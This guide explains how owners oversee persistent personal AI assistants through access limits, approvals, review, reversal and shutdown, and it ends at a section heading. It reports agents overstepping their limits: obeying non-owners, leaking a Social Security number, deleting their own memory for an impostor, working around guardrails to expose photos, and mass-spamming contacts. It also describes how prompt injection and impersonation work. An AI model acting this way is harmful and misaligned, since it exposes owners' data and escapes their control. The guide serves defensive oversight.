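# Overseeing a persistent personal AI assistant: access, approval, review, reversal and shutdown

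## What a persistent assistant is and where its owner can intervene

A persistent personal AI assistant is an AI system that keeps information between sessions and can act in its owner's accounts, including on a schedule. It answers email, moves appointments, edits files and fills in web forms, often when nobody is at a screen. It uses the same kind of language model that answers questions in a chat window, but adds saved notes, standing access to outside accounts, and triggers that start work without a new request.

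The owner is the person who sets the assistant up and may change or withdraw its permissions. The provider is the company or project that supplies the assistant or the model behind it. The provider shapes what the assistant does through training and built-in restrictions, while the owner uses instructions, permissions and settings. The owner controls the assistant by limiting what it can access, deciding when it must ask for approval, checking what it did, undoing its mistakes and, if necessary, shutting it down.

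### The assistants on offer in October 2026

MK reports in *Your AI agent will run your errands* that two open-source projects, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, drew heavy community activity in 2026. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which has since moved to a foundation, and Nous Research develops Hermes Agent. Both let people run an assistant on their own hardware or a cheap rented server, connect it to email, calendar, files and messaging apps, and then largely leave it alone.

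The large companies host the assistant themselves. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) announced the product's Australian launch in July and describes an agent that keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked. Google still labels Spark experimental and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, according to its *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw and gave each one its own virtual machine, a personal computer emulated in the cloud, so it can keep working in the background.

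OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. The Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts an early trial by the journalist Casey Newton, in which a dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. The same article describes another product, Instinct, only as a messaging-based agent for personal use, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* lists it among dots' rivals.

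### One email, from arrival to reply

A hypothetical three-person design studio has an assistant that files drawings, moves meetings and answers clients. Each working day it takes 60 actions that change something, or 300 a week. One of the three people set it up and is its owner. On a Tuesday morning, a client writes to ask whether Thursday's presentation can move to the following week.

An event or a timer starts the assistant's work. In Gemini Spark the owner can set up a Gmail monitor, a schedule that runs whenever an incoming email matches a filter. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of Spark drafting a reply when a manager sends a message with an action item. OpenClaw checks at intervals instead. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works, based on the project's documentation of February 2026. By default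 a background check, the "heartbeat", runs every 30 minutes (every hour in some configurations) and has the model work through a short checklist. With the default setting, the client's email might therefore wait up to half an hour before anything happens. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code and the owner sees nothing. OpenClaw also runs scheduled jobs at exact times, such as a briefing at seven each morning.

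The next part is the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests, stores its memory and applies limits. Before the model sees the email, the harness assembles the text that goes with it. On every turn, OpenClaw inserts a set of instruction files that cover operating rules, the assistant's persona and boundaries, the owner, the tools and the heartbeat checklist. These files and the email must all fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. OpenClaw cuts each file off at 20,000 characters unless the owner changes the setting, so a rule near the end of a very long file may never reach the model.

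Shapira and colleagues note that the file about tools serves only as guidance and does not control which tools the assistant can use. A line in it such as "never delete a client's email" is a standing instruction, a rule in ordinary language meant to hold until the owner withdraws it. It works only as far as the model follows it. An enforced limit is one that software or an account setting applies, so it holds whether or not the model follows instructions.

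After reading the email and the files, the model produces text that includes a request to look at the calendar. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the harness passes the request to a connector, which lets an assistant read or change an outside service. The connector presents an access token, a credential that lets it use the account without the password until the token expires or someone revokes it. A token can carry an enforced limit. *Agents of Chaos* gives the example of read-only access to Google Calendar through OAuth, a common standard for granting such access. With that token, the studio's assistant can find a free slot next week, but its attempt to move the presentation will fail.

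Whether the assistant sends the drafted reply on its own depends on the product. Google designed Spark to show an approval prompt, which asks the owner to allow or refuse an action before it happens, for outgoing messages, changes to data, purchases and web forms. Muse also asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but it does some tasks that Meta considers low-risk without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. The OpenClaw assistants in *Agents of Chaos* answered routine emails on their own and contacted their owners over Discord, a chat service, when a message looked suspicious or unusual.

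After replying, the assistant may save something to memory, which is whatever it stores and reads back in later sessions. In OpenClaw, memory consists of plain text files. The assistant keeps running notes in daily logs, which it only adds to. A separate long-term file holds preferences and decisions, and the harness loads it in private sessions but never in group chats. When a session outgrows the context window, the harness prompts the model to save anything worth keeping, then replaces the older parts of the session with a summary (compaction).

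Even an assistant's recall of recent events can depend on the model following an instruction. OpenClaw's documentation says that the logs for today and yesterday are read at the start of each session. Shapira and colleagues found that these logs were not on the list of files the harness inserts, but that a line in the default rules tells the model to read them. They could not settle the point from the source code. If they are right, the studio's assistant will have Monday's record of its promises available on Tuesday only if the model follows that instruction.

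The assistant can also edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. This is convenient when the owner says "always copy me in on quotations" and the assistant saves that as a lasting rule, but it also means the current rules may differ from the ones the owner wrote.

### What changes when the assistant persists

Much of the direct evidence on how such assistants behave with real accounts comes from *Agents of Chaos*. The study ran six OpenClaw assistants on isolated cloud machines, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The assistants had live email, Discord, lasting memory and unrestricted access to the command line, with no limits on tool use. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The resulting eleven case studies include assistants obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing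 sensitive information and making destructive changes to the system. A study of this design can prove that a failure is possible but can't measure how often it happens, and the permissions were wider than a careful owner would grant.

A persistent assistant can carry a misunderstanding into later sessions, whereas in a chat without memory it usually ends when the user closes the window. Suppose the studio's assistant wrongly notes in its long-term file that a client accepts quotations without tax. The harness loads the note again in the next private session, and every later quotation to that client may repeat the mistake. Memories can also be lost. In *Agents of Chaos*, continuity of memory between sessions was "fairly unreliable", so an owner could not count on a correction surviving either.

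In a chat, a person also reads each answer before doing anything with it, while a scheduled assistant acts before its owner has reviewed the result. Google warns Spark's users that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline, and it advises them not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive. OpenAI has narrowed this problem for the work a dot does when it has no assignment. The Indian Express reports that this "proactive research" in connected apps is read-only, so the dot cannot send messages or change content while doing it.

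*Agents of Chaos* provides limited evidence about unattended action because people initiated most of what the assistants did. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs were buggy and often failed to run. Even after an upgrade on 10 February, the researchers saw no assistant set itself a chain of future tasks unless a person had told it to. Background work is a main selling point of the consumer products released since then, so the study probably understates how much a current assistant does alone.

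A persistent assistant also keeps its access after a task ends. A person who opens the calendar to move one meeting closes it afterwards, but the assistant's token remains valid after the reply to the client has gone. When Spark works in a browser on Google's servers, it saves cookies for later sessions, including those that keep it signed in to websites, until the owner deletes them or Google does so automatically. Standing access also increases what the assistant can reach while carrying out a small request. Khaleej Times reports that in the week of Muse's launch, Meta employees flagged a case in which someone asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it worked around its guardrails and exposed the person's iCloud photos. An action like this, outside what the owner asked for, is called overreach, even if the permissions allow it.

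### Where the owner can step in

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents that write and change code for them. They found four forms of oversight: setting controls before the agent receives a task, planning jointly with it, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. They argue that earlier research portrayed oversight mainly as reacting during the work and checking at the end, whereas these developers also did a good deal beforehand. A persistent assistant needs a fifth form, stopping it, because it can start again the next day without being asked. The five forms apply to the client's email as follows.

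| Form of oversight | When it takes effect | In the studio |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in advance | Before any email arrives | The owner grants read-only access to the calendar |
| Joint planning | Before the assistant starts on the request | The owner corrects the list of dates it proposes to offer |
| Live monitoring | While the assistant works | The owner follows the steps, or answers an approval prompt before the reply goes out |
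| Later review | After the reply has gone | The owner checks the sent message and the calendar against the log |
| Stopping | At any point | The owner cancels the task, pauses the schedule or revokes the token |

The log here is an action log, a time-stamped record of what the assistant did, as distinct from what it says it did.

The four forms are a sound but narrow starting point. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and Dhanorkar and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. More recently, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They again found people setting limits in advance, following execution and reviewing results, which supports most of the list. Their participants understood an agent mainly through what they could see and check, and were much less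 sure what it did out of view.

Both studies concern people who write software, which matters more than the sample sizes. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The studio does not have that shortcut, because no test suite can confirm that a reply struck the right tone with a client. It also cannot take back a sent email the way a developer can restore an earlier version of a file. The researchers expect people outside their group of heavy users to find oversight harder.

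Sources disagree about how much owners can rely on live monitoring. Google calls active supervision the most important protection for people who use Spark, and gives them a panel that lists completed and planned steps and a button for taking over the browser. A dot's owner can similarly open its computer to check on it, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. But *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that intervening in an agent's actions, whether in real time or after the fact, reaches structural limits once systems pursue goals by acting. It cites a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre, which calls for guardrails to be in place before deployment.

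The studio's numbers support the second view, at least for routine work. Sixty changes in an eight-hour day is one every eight minutes. An owner who watched them all would save little time, and one who had to approve them all would develop approval fatigue, a loss of attention that leads people to approve repeated prompts without judging them. Most oversight therefore comes from limits set in advance and later review, with live attention reserved for the few actions that could do real damage. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the developers' accounts; neither interview study measured which form of oversight prevents the most harm.

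The nearest stop button may stop less than the owner expects. In Spark, the stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing. Gemini then looks for a way to continue the task, possibly in a remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the task, the owner has to press a separate stop button in Spark's text box.

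## Deciding what the assistant may reach and do

An owner sets the first limits when connecting the assistant to an account. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom applied this principle to AI agents. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

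The agencies wrote their advice for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and they illustrate it with invented scenarios rather than tests of which measures work. A design studio that followed it strictly would probably keep its assistant out of client correspondence altogether. But their approach to granting access applies to a small team with little change.

### From a list of tasks to a grant

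The owner begins by listing tasks specific enough to show what access each one needs, such as "offer the client new dates when they ask to move a meeting" rather than just "email". The agencies also advise considering lower-risk solutions, including getting rid of low-value processes, so some tasks drop off the list at this stage. For example, a mail filter can sort newsletters without any AI.

The owner notes beside each task the least access the assistant needs to finish it. To offer new dates, the studio's assistant has to read the client's message, see when the owner is free and write some text. It does not need to delete email or read the other two designers' mail. The agencies give two examples of excessive access that a small team could easily repeat: a calendar bot that can see all meetings, not just its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

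The owner then grants access on a sign-in screen that lists the permissions the connector requests. The connector's developer chose that list, and the owner may not be able to shorten it. Users of n8n, a tool for automating work between apps, discussed this problem in the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ*. The tool's built-in Gmail connection requested permission to change and compose mail as well as read it, and sign-in failed when a user tried to grant read access alone. The solution was a custom credential that requested only the read permission. Google asks developers to justify the permissions they request, according to its *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, but a justified permission can still exceed what a particular owner needs.

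To test the limits on the assistant's access, the owner asks it to do things that should fail, such as sending an email to the owner's second address or opening a file outside the chosen folder. The account's permissions must block the action. If the assistant only replies that it isn't allowed to, the owner has seen how the model behaved once but still doesn't know whether the permissions would have stopped it.

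The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments.

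The more harm a mistake could do, the more evidence the owner needs before giving the assistant wider permissions. Suppose the assistant drafts replies for two weeks and the owner finds no serious errors. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as about three serious errors every two weeks (the upper 95% confidence limit). Three misfiled drawings would be a nuisance, but three wrong replies might lose the studio a client, so the studio needs a longer trial before it lets the assistant send anything.

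Adding one connection can make an assistant much riskier. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to email him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his own account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. The digest had to reach only one address, but a messaging app can reach everyone in the owner's contacts. A cap on messages per hour or a list of permitted recipients would have contained the damage, whatever the cause.

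### What Google and Microsoft let an owner separate

An account permission can be only as precise as the service allows. The table compares Google's permissions for Gmail, and those in its *CalendarScopes* and *DriveScopes*, with those in Microsoft's permissions reference.

| What the owner wants to allow | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Read email and do nothing else | Yes | Yes |
| See who wrote, but not the message text | Yes | Yes |
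| Write drafts, but not send them | No | Yes, but deleting comes with it |
| Send email, but not read it | Yes | Yes |
| Change email, but not delete it permanently | Yes, but sending comes with it | No |
| See when the owner is free, but no event details | Yes | No, but it can hide event descriptions and attachments |
| Add or move appointments, but not delete them | No | No |
| Read files, but not change them | Yes | Yes |
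| Reach only selected files | Yes | In some cases |

The most important gap for the studio is in Gmail, where any permission that lets an assistant save a draft also lets it send one. The account therefore cannot enforce a "drafts only" rule. An owner who wants the account to block sending can grant read access alone and have the assistant write suggested replies in a document for a person to copy. Microsoft has a permission that allows drafts without sending, but it also lets the assistant read, change and delete mail. Neither company's mail permissions limit whom the assistant may write to.

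Besides its permissions for viewing and editing calendars, Google offers one that covers only secondary calendars the app created. With this and the permission to see free times, the studio's assistant can enter proposed dates on its own calendar, while a person moves the real appointment.

Google offers a permission that applies to individual files. The forum thread *Google Drive builtin app verification* quotes the company's description, which says the permission covers new files and existing ones that the user opens with the app or shares with it through a file picker. The owner can therefore share one project's drawings and keep the rest out of reach, although the assistant can still overwrite the drawings it has. Microsoft labels its general permission for changing files "Have full access to user files", so the owner should assume that it includes deletion. Microsoft can also limit some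 permissions to selected items or to the app's own folder.

A team should also check whose data a permission covers. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which an app uses on behalf of a signed-in person, from application permissions, which an app uses without anyone signed in. An application permission to read mail lets the app read every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it. If the assistant serves only one of the three designers, a delegated permission is enough.

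Microsoft also lists a permission, offline_access, that lets an app see and update data even when the owner is not using the app. It adds no new kind of access, but an assistant that works overnight needs something like it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, which is nearly the opposite. A persistent assistant's job has no natural end, so its owner has to remember to revoke access.

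### Sorting actions by consequence

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A new owner has no good figures for likelihood, so it makes sense to start with impact and reversibility. The owner should also ask whether an action affects people outside the team, because that often determines whether it can be undone. The studio can restore a file name by itself, but it needs the client's cooperation to return a meeting to its original time.

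The table divides the studio's 60 daily actions on invented but plausible numbers.

| Action | Times a day | What could go wrong | Affects outsiders | Can the studio undo it? | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a project's record | 18 | Someone relies on a wrong note | No | Yes | Allowed in one project folder |
| File or rename a drawing | 24 | A designer works from the wrong version | No | Yes, if the earlier version survives | Allowed for selected files |
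| Move an internal meeting | 4 | A colleague misses it | No | Until the meeting has passed | Proposes a time on its own calendar |
| Move a client meeting | 3 | The client arrives at the wrong time | Yes | Only with the client's help | Proposes a time on its own calendar |
| Answer a routine client question | 9 | The client acts on wrong information | Yes | No, it can only send a correction | Writes the text; a person sends it |
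| Send a quotation or agree to extra work | 1 | The studio owes work at the wrong price | Yes | No | Writes the text; a person sends it |
| Share a folder outside the studio | 1 | Confidential drawings leak | Yes | It can end access, but not the disclosure | None |
| Permanently delete an email or drawing | 0 | Work disappears | Possibly | No | None |

An action needs as much caution as its riskiest feature calls for. A two-line reply to a client takes seconds and usually does no harm, but it reaches an outsider and nobody can unsend it, so it needs more caution than renaming 24 drawings. On these numbers, 14 of the 60 daily actions reach someone outside the studio.

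The table omits reading because it changes nothing, but an assistant that has read a confidential file can reveal its contents through any outgoing channel. The owner should therefore judge reading and sending together. Broad read access is much safer when the assistant can't pass on what it finds by email, messaging app or web form.

### Where an enforced limit can sit

An owner can place an enforced limit in the account, around the assistant or inside the harness.

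| Type of limit | How it works | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Account permission | The email, calendar or file service rejects requests outside the grant | Bad use of granted access, such as a wrong reply |
| Separate account or machine | The assistant has its own address, or a computer that holds only what it needs | Misuse of anything the owner connects or forwards to it |
| Harness rule | The harness checks each use of its built-in tools | The same action by another route, such as the command line |
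| Command filter | The harness compares a command's text with allowed and forbidden patterns | A different command with the same effect |
| Sandbox | Software confines commands to certain files | Damage to files inside the sandbox |

Account permissions are the best foundation for limiting an assistant's access because the check happens outside the assistant's own system. Microsoft's service, for example, authorises an app's requests only after a user or administrator consents to the permission.

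Giving the assistant a separate account limits the access that can be misused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys and only the permissions its role requires. The studio could give its assistant its own email address and forward only project enquiries to it. A separate machine offers less protection if the owner then connects everything to it. The assistants in *Agents of Chaos* were isolated but had live email, and they still disclosed sensitive information.

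Limits inside the harness matter most to people who run an assistant on their own hardware and let it use the command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses for coding agents and examined 290 public reports of file misuse. A harness rule can stop the built-in reading tool from opening a private file, but the model can still print the file with an ordinary shell command. A filter that blocks rm, the usual delete command, does not catch a line of Python that deletes the file. Filters can also fail when an approved command, such as one for building a program, runs a malicious script that reads the user's login key.

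A sandbox limits the effects of the assistant's actions, but it may not be switched on. Of the six harnesses Zhong and colleagues compared, one had no sandbox and three left it off by default. The other two turned it on but offered to rerun a failed command outside it. If none of the listed tasks needs the command line, removing the assistant's access to it closes the easiest way around the harness's other rules.

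These limits are not enforced if the assistant can edit them, so an owner should keep the settings that restrict the assistant somewhere it cannot write. The agencies likewise advise prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges, and they recommend overlapping controls. For example, an owner who lets the assistant save drafts in Gmail needs a harness rule to block sending.

### Whether narrow access defeats the purpose

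An assistant with little access can do little, which is the obvious objection to restricting access. The studio's assistant, for example, cannot suggest a date without seeing some form of calendar. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against excessive data collection, acknowledges in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that these services become more useful as they reach more and better data. It worries that companies will loosen controls as a result.

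Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence that tighter control need not make an assistant less capable. They built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them and lets the user adjust access rules during the work. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and needed fewer interactions with the user. But the researchers tested their own system, only on coding agents' file work, and the tasks were easy enough that almost every attempt succeeded. Because YoloFS lets access change during the work, the result is little evidence about how well an assistant would do with narrow access fixed in advance, and it is no evidence about email.

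The same researchers found that sandboxes with badly fitted limits blocked legitimate work, such as running tests and building programs, and that repeated offers to run without a sandbox led users to turn it off entirely. An owner who keeps hitting a limit during ordinary work should therefore adjust that one permission before giving up on restrictions.

For the studio, the starting access in the table lets 42 of the 60 daily actions go ahead without anyone's help. The share of time saved is smaller, since answering a client takes longer than filing a drawing. But the assistant still writes the ten daily replies and quotations, so a person only has to read and send them. At a minute each, that takes ten minutes a day, which is reasonable while the studio finds out how often the drafts are wrong.

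## Whose instructions the assistant follows: owners, colleagues and strangers

An assistant that handles email receives text from anyone who knows the address. In the design studio's invented figures, up to 12 of the assistant's 60 daily actions (nine replies and three moved client meetings) start with a message from outside. Clients may ask for a new date or a copy of a drawing, but they have no authority over the assistant. A language model can't reliably tell a request from an order, though a human receptionist usually can.

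### Why a model confuses content with commands

The model receives the owner's instructions and the incoming email as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence, and that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in an email, web page or document so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

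Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, but developers can fix it by sending the command and the customer's input separately. The database then never treats the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

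Developers can still make attacks harder by training models to put the user's instructions first, marking outside text as data and filtering suspicious messages. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models have become less vulnerable to crude embedded commands, and the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

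Some misleading emails contain no command. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and claims the department head has approved it. An honest employee and a fraudster could send exactly the same words, so the researchers conclude that any fixed rule for handling such claims will either block some genuine requests or let some false ones through. Their argument is informal, and it applies only while the assistant has no other evidence, such as confirmation by phone from the department head.

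They also tested how well models keep to what the user has delegated, using 4,200 pairs of professional emails. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54% of the emails with the claim and 50% of those without it, so the claim mattered less than the model's general tendency to overstep. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied even more often, to 88% and 85%. Both are older open models, so the percentages don't carry over to current products, but they show that training against prompt injection can fail to teach a model the limits of its task.

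Two other results matter for an assistant that answers clients. When one message contained several requests, the models treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases. An email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks failed against 96.7% of attacks once an automated attacker adapted to it. An owner should therefore put little weight on a provider's good score against a fixed list of known attacks.

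### What assistants did for people who were not their owners

The assistants in *Agents of Chaos* faced this problem with real accounts. In the second case study, people other than the owner asked two assistants, Mira and Doug, to run commands, transfer files and disclose emails. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, and they carried out most requests that didn't look openly harmful, even when doing so did nothing for their owner. A researcher claimed to be short of time when asking another assistant, Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, for emails. Ash gave the researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine unrelated emails.

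In the third case study, an assistant called Jarvis managed the mailbox of an invented owner, where Shapira and colleagues had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the number, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number. For the studio, this means an instruction such as "never reveal bank details" may fail when someone asks for a copy of the correspondence.

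In the eighth, a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner on Discord. In the channel where Ash had refused this person's requests before, Ash checked the account's permanent user ID and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It then deleted the files holding its memory, persona and tool settings, and let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access.

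Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the assistant's instructions. This would help on Discord, but other services may not have permanent IDs, and the model still has to follow the instruction. A small team can avoid much of the problem by changing permissions only on a settings page that requires a sign-in. The assistant then never has to judge whether a message asking for wider access came from the owner.

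The assistants also refused many requests. One rejected every attempt to make it spread malicious instructions to other agents, and another declined to forge an email's sender address. Jarvis had disclosed the emails but refused to alter them in storage, although it was technically able to. When a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira in a shared channel about the pattern, and Mira wrote that it would stop accepting such requests from that person.

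Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor controlled his accounts. This refusal was weaker than it looked, because they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor supposedly controlled, and a real impostor would have passed the same check.

These cases show what can happen but not how often, and the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to pass as the owner and failed before one succeeded, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an assistant will refuse the next attempt.

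Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom the assistant serves, whom it is dealing with and whom its actions affect. Without one, their assistants tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully, and in a team that could easily be a colleague rather than the owner.

### Dividing authority among three people

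According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, its developers support an installation for a single operator or for a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares its authority to use them. The developers advise owners to decide first who can contact the assistant and then where it can act, and to assume that someone may still manipulate the model. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that an assistant connected to a shared channel may accept instructions from anyone in it.

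The studio should therefore keep clients and freelancers out of the channel where it instructs the assistant. If a freelancer needs an assistant, a separate installation with its own credentials is safer. The three designers can share one installation and could divide authority over it as follows.

| Person | May ask for | May approve | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Any studio task | Messages on their own projects, and on any project whose lead is away | Permissions, standing instructions and schedules |
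| Deputy | Any studio task | Messages on their own projects, and on any project when its lead and the owner are away | May restrict or stop the assistant at any time, but widen its access only when the owner is away |
| Third designer | Tasks on their own projects | Messages on their own projects | May pause the assistant, then tell the owner |
| Client | A new date or an answer, which the assistant drafts | Nothing | Nothing |
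| Stranger | Nothing; the assistant passes the message to a person | Nothing | Nothing |

The studio has a deputy because scheduled tasks keep running when the owner is ill or on a plane. The deputy needs a separate administrator sign-in, where the product allows one, and should test it before an emergency. A shared password would make it hard to tell who had changed a setting. The deputy can restrict access freely, since doing so unnecessarily usually sets the studio back by a few hours' work, but extending access unnecessarily can expose a client's files.

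Much of the table depends on the designers following it. OpenClaw's developers describe its roles for teammates as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation. The approval column is easier to enforce while the assistant only drafts replies. If each designer sends them from a personal account, approving a message requires signing in to that account.

### Whose mailbox the assistant may use

A shared assistant with access to the owner's mailbox can disclose private information to the other designers even without an attack. For example, the third designer might ask what a client last said about fees, and the assistant might find the answer in the owner's correspondence with the accountant and pass it on.

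David C recommends a principle from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For the studio, this means the assistant should use only what the person asking could open without it. The easiest way to do this is to connect the shared project mailbox but not the three personal ones. A designer who wants help with personal mail should have a separate assistant.

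Giving each person a separate assistant on the same OpenClaw installation may not keep their conversations private. By default, an assistant running outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other assistant on that installation, including those with other users. The owner can restrict this access, but the developers recommend separate installations for people who don't trust one another.

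The principle is harder to apply to clients, who can't see the studio's calendar. While the assistant processes client email, a reasonable compromise is to let it see the designers' free times but not event details or other clients' files. A manipulated assistant could then reveal only the designers' availability.

### When colleagues disagree or leave

Suppose the deputy tells the assistant to prepare a quotation for sending and the third designer tells it to wait. An assistant that follows the latest or most insistent message could do either. The studio's rule should be that an instruction to wait takes priority until the two have talked. The project's lead then decides what the client receives. The owner decides what the assistant may do, but setting it up does not give the owner the final say on a colleague's project.

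When someone leaves, the owner should remove them from the assistant's channel that day and revoke any access tokens for their accounts. The studio also has to change any shared passwords and reassign approvals and scheduled tasks. If the owner is the one leaving, the deputy takes over before the owner's accounts close. The handover is much easier if the assistant's subscription and email address belong to the studio from the start.

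### What to tell colleagues and correspondents

Colleagues need to know which mailboxes and folders the assistant reads, who its owner and deputy are, and how to pause it. They should also know that their messages may leave the studio. IMDA notes that OpenClaw typically relies on an outside company's model, so messages, files and emails may go to that company without the user realising. A designer who has promised a client confidentiality has to check whether that promise allows the client's information to be shared this way.

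In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected publicly. A short notice would let the studio's clients raise such concerns earlier. For example, the studio's email signature could read: "An AI assistant drafts some of our replies. One of us reads each reply before sending it. Please phone us about anything confidential." The studio would have to change the second sentence as soon as it let the assistant send messages without review.

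A would-be attacker who reads the notice also learns that there is an assistant to manipulate. That added risk is small if the studio relies on limited access and human approval rather than secrecy. The benefit to honest clients is greater, since they can decide what to put in an email and whom to call when a reply looks odd.

### A request the assistant cannot verify

On Tuesday, the client who wants to move Thursday's presentation adds in the same email that a contractor needs the full drawings and that the third designer has already agreed. The assistant may draft an answer to the request for a new date, because clients may ask for one, but that authority doesn't extend to the drawings.

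The claim about the third designer may well be true, so the assistant passes the email to that designer, who remembers the conversation or phones the client on a number the studio already has. If the claim is correct, the designer shares the folder. The assistant has no permission to share it, so it can't release the drawings that way even if it misses the second request or believes it without checking. The remaining risk is that it writes a draft promising the drawings, which the designer can correct before sending.

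### Who answers for what the assistant sends

When an assistant does harm, several people and companies may share the blame. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, Ash disabled its own email setup at the request of someone who was not its owner. Shapira and colleagues raise but do not settle the question of who was at fault: the requester, the owner who had not configured access controls, the harness's developers or the model's provider.

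The European Union's AI Act settles only a small part of this. It places duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The definition in *Article 3* excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10), in the 2024 text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, also exempts individuals from deployer duties when their use is purely personal. Someone whose assistant sorts family email therefore has no such duties. The studio serves clients, so it can't rely on this exclusion.

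The act's duty to arrange human oversight applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems, as set out in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. The studio would not normally have this duty if the assistant handles only ordinary scheduling and client email, but it could if it used the assistant to screen job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* include the reasons for postponing the high-risk dates, so a business whose use might count as high-risk should check the amended text.

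The exclusion for personal use applies only to duties under the AI Act. Contract, agency and data protection law can still apply to what an assistant does to other people, and these laws differ between countries. A client who receives a wrong quotation from the studio's address will turn to the studio first, even if the studio may later have a claim against a provider. The studio should therefore expect to be held responsible for every message the assistant sends in its name.

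Inside the studio, the person who approves a message is responsible for its content, and the owner is responsible for the access that let the assistant send it. If the third designer approves a quotation with the wrong price, that designer has to correct the mistake with the client. If the assistant sends the quotation without approval because the owner left sending switched on, the owner has to correct it.

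## Keeping standing instructions and memory correct

Many of an owner's rules remain standing instructions because account settings can't express rules such as "offer clients afternoon slots first". A standing instruction works only while its text is in the model's context window, and in a long session the harness may remove that text without notifying the owner.

### How Summer Yue lost her emails

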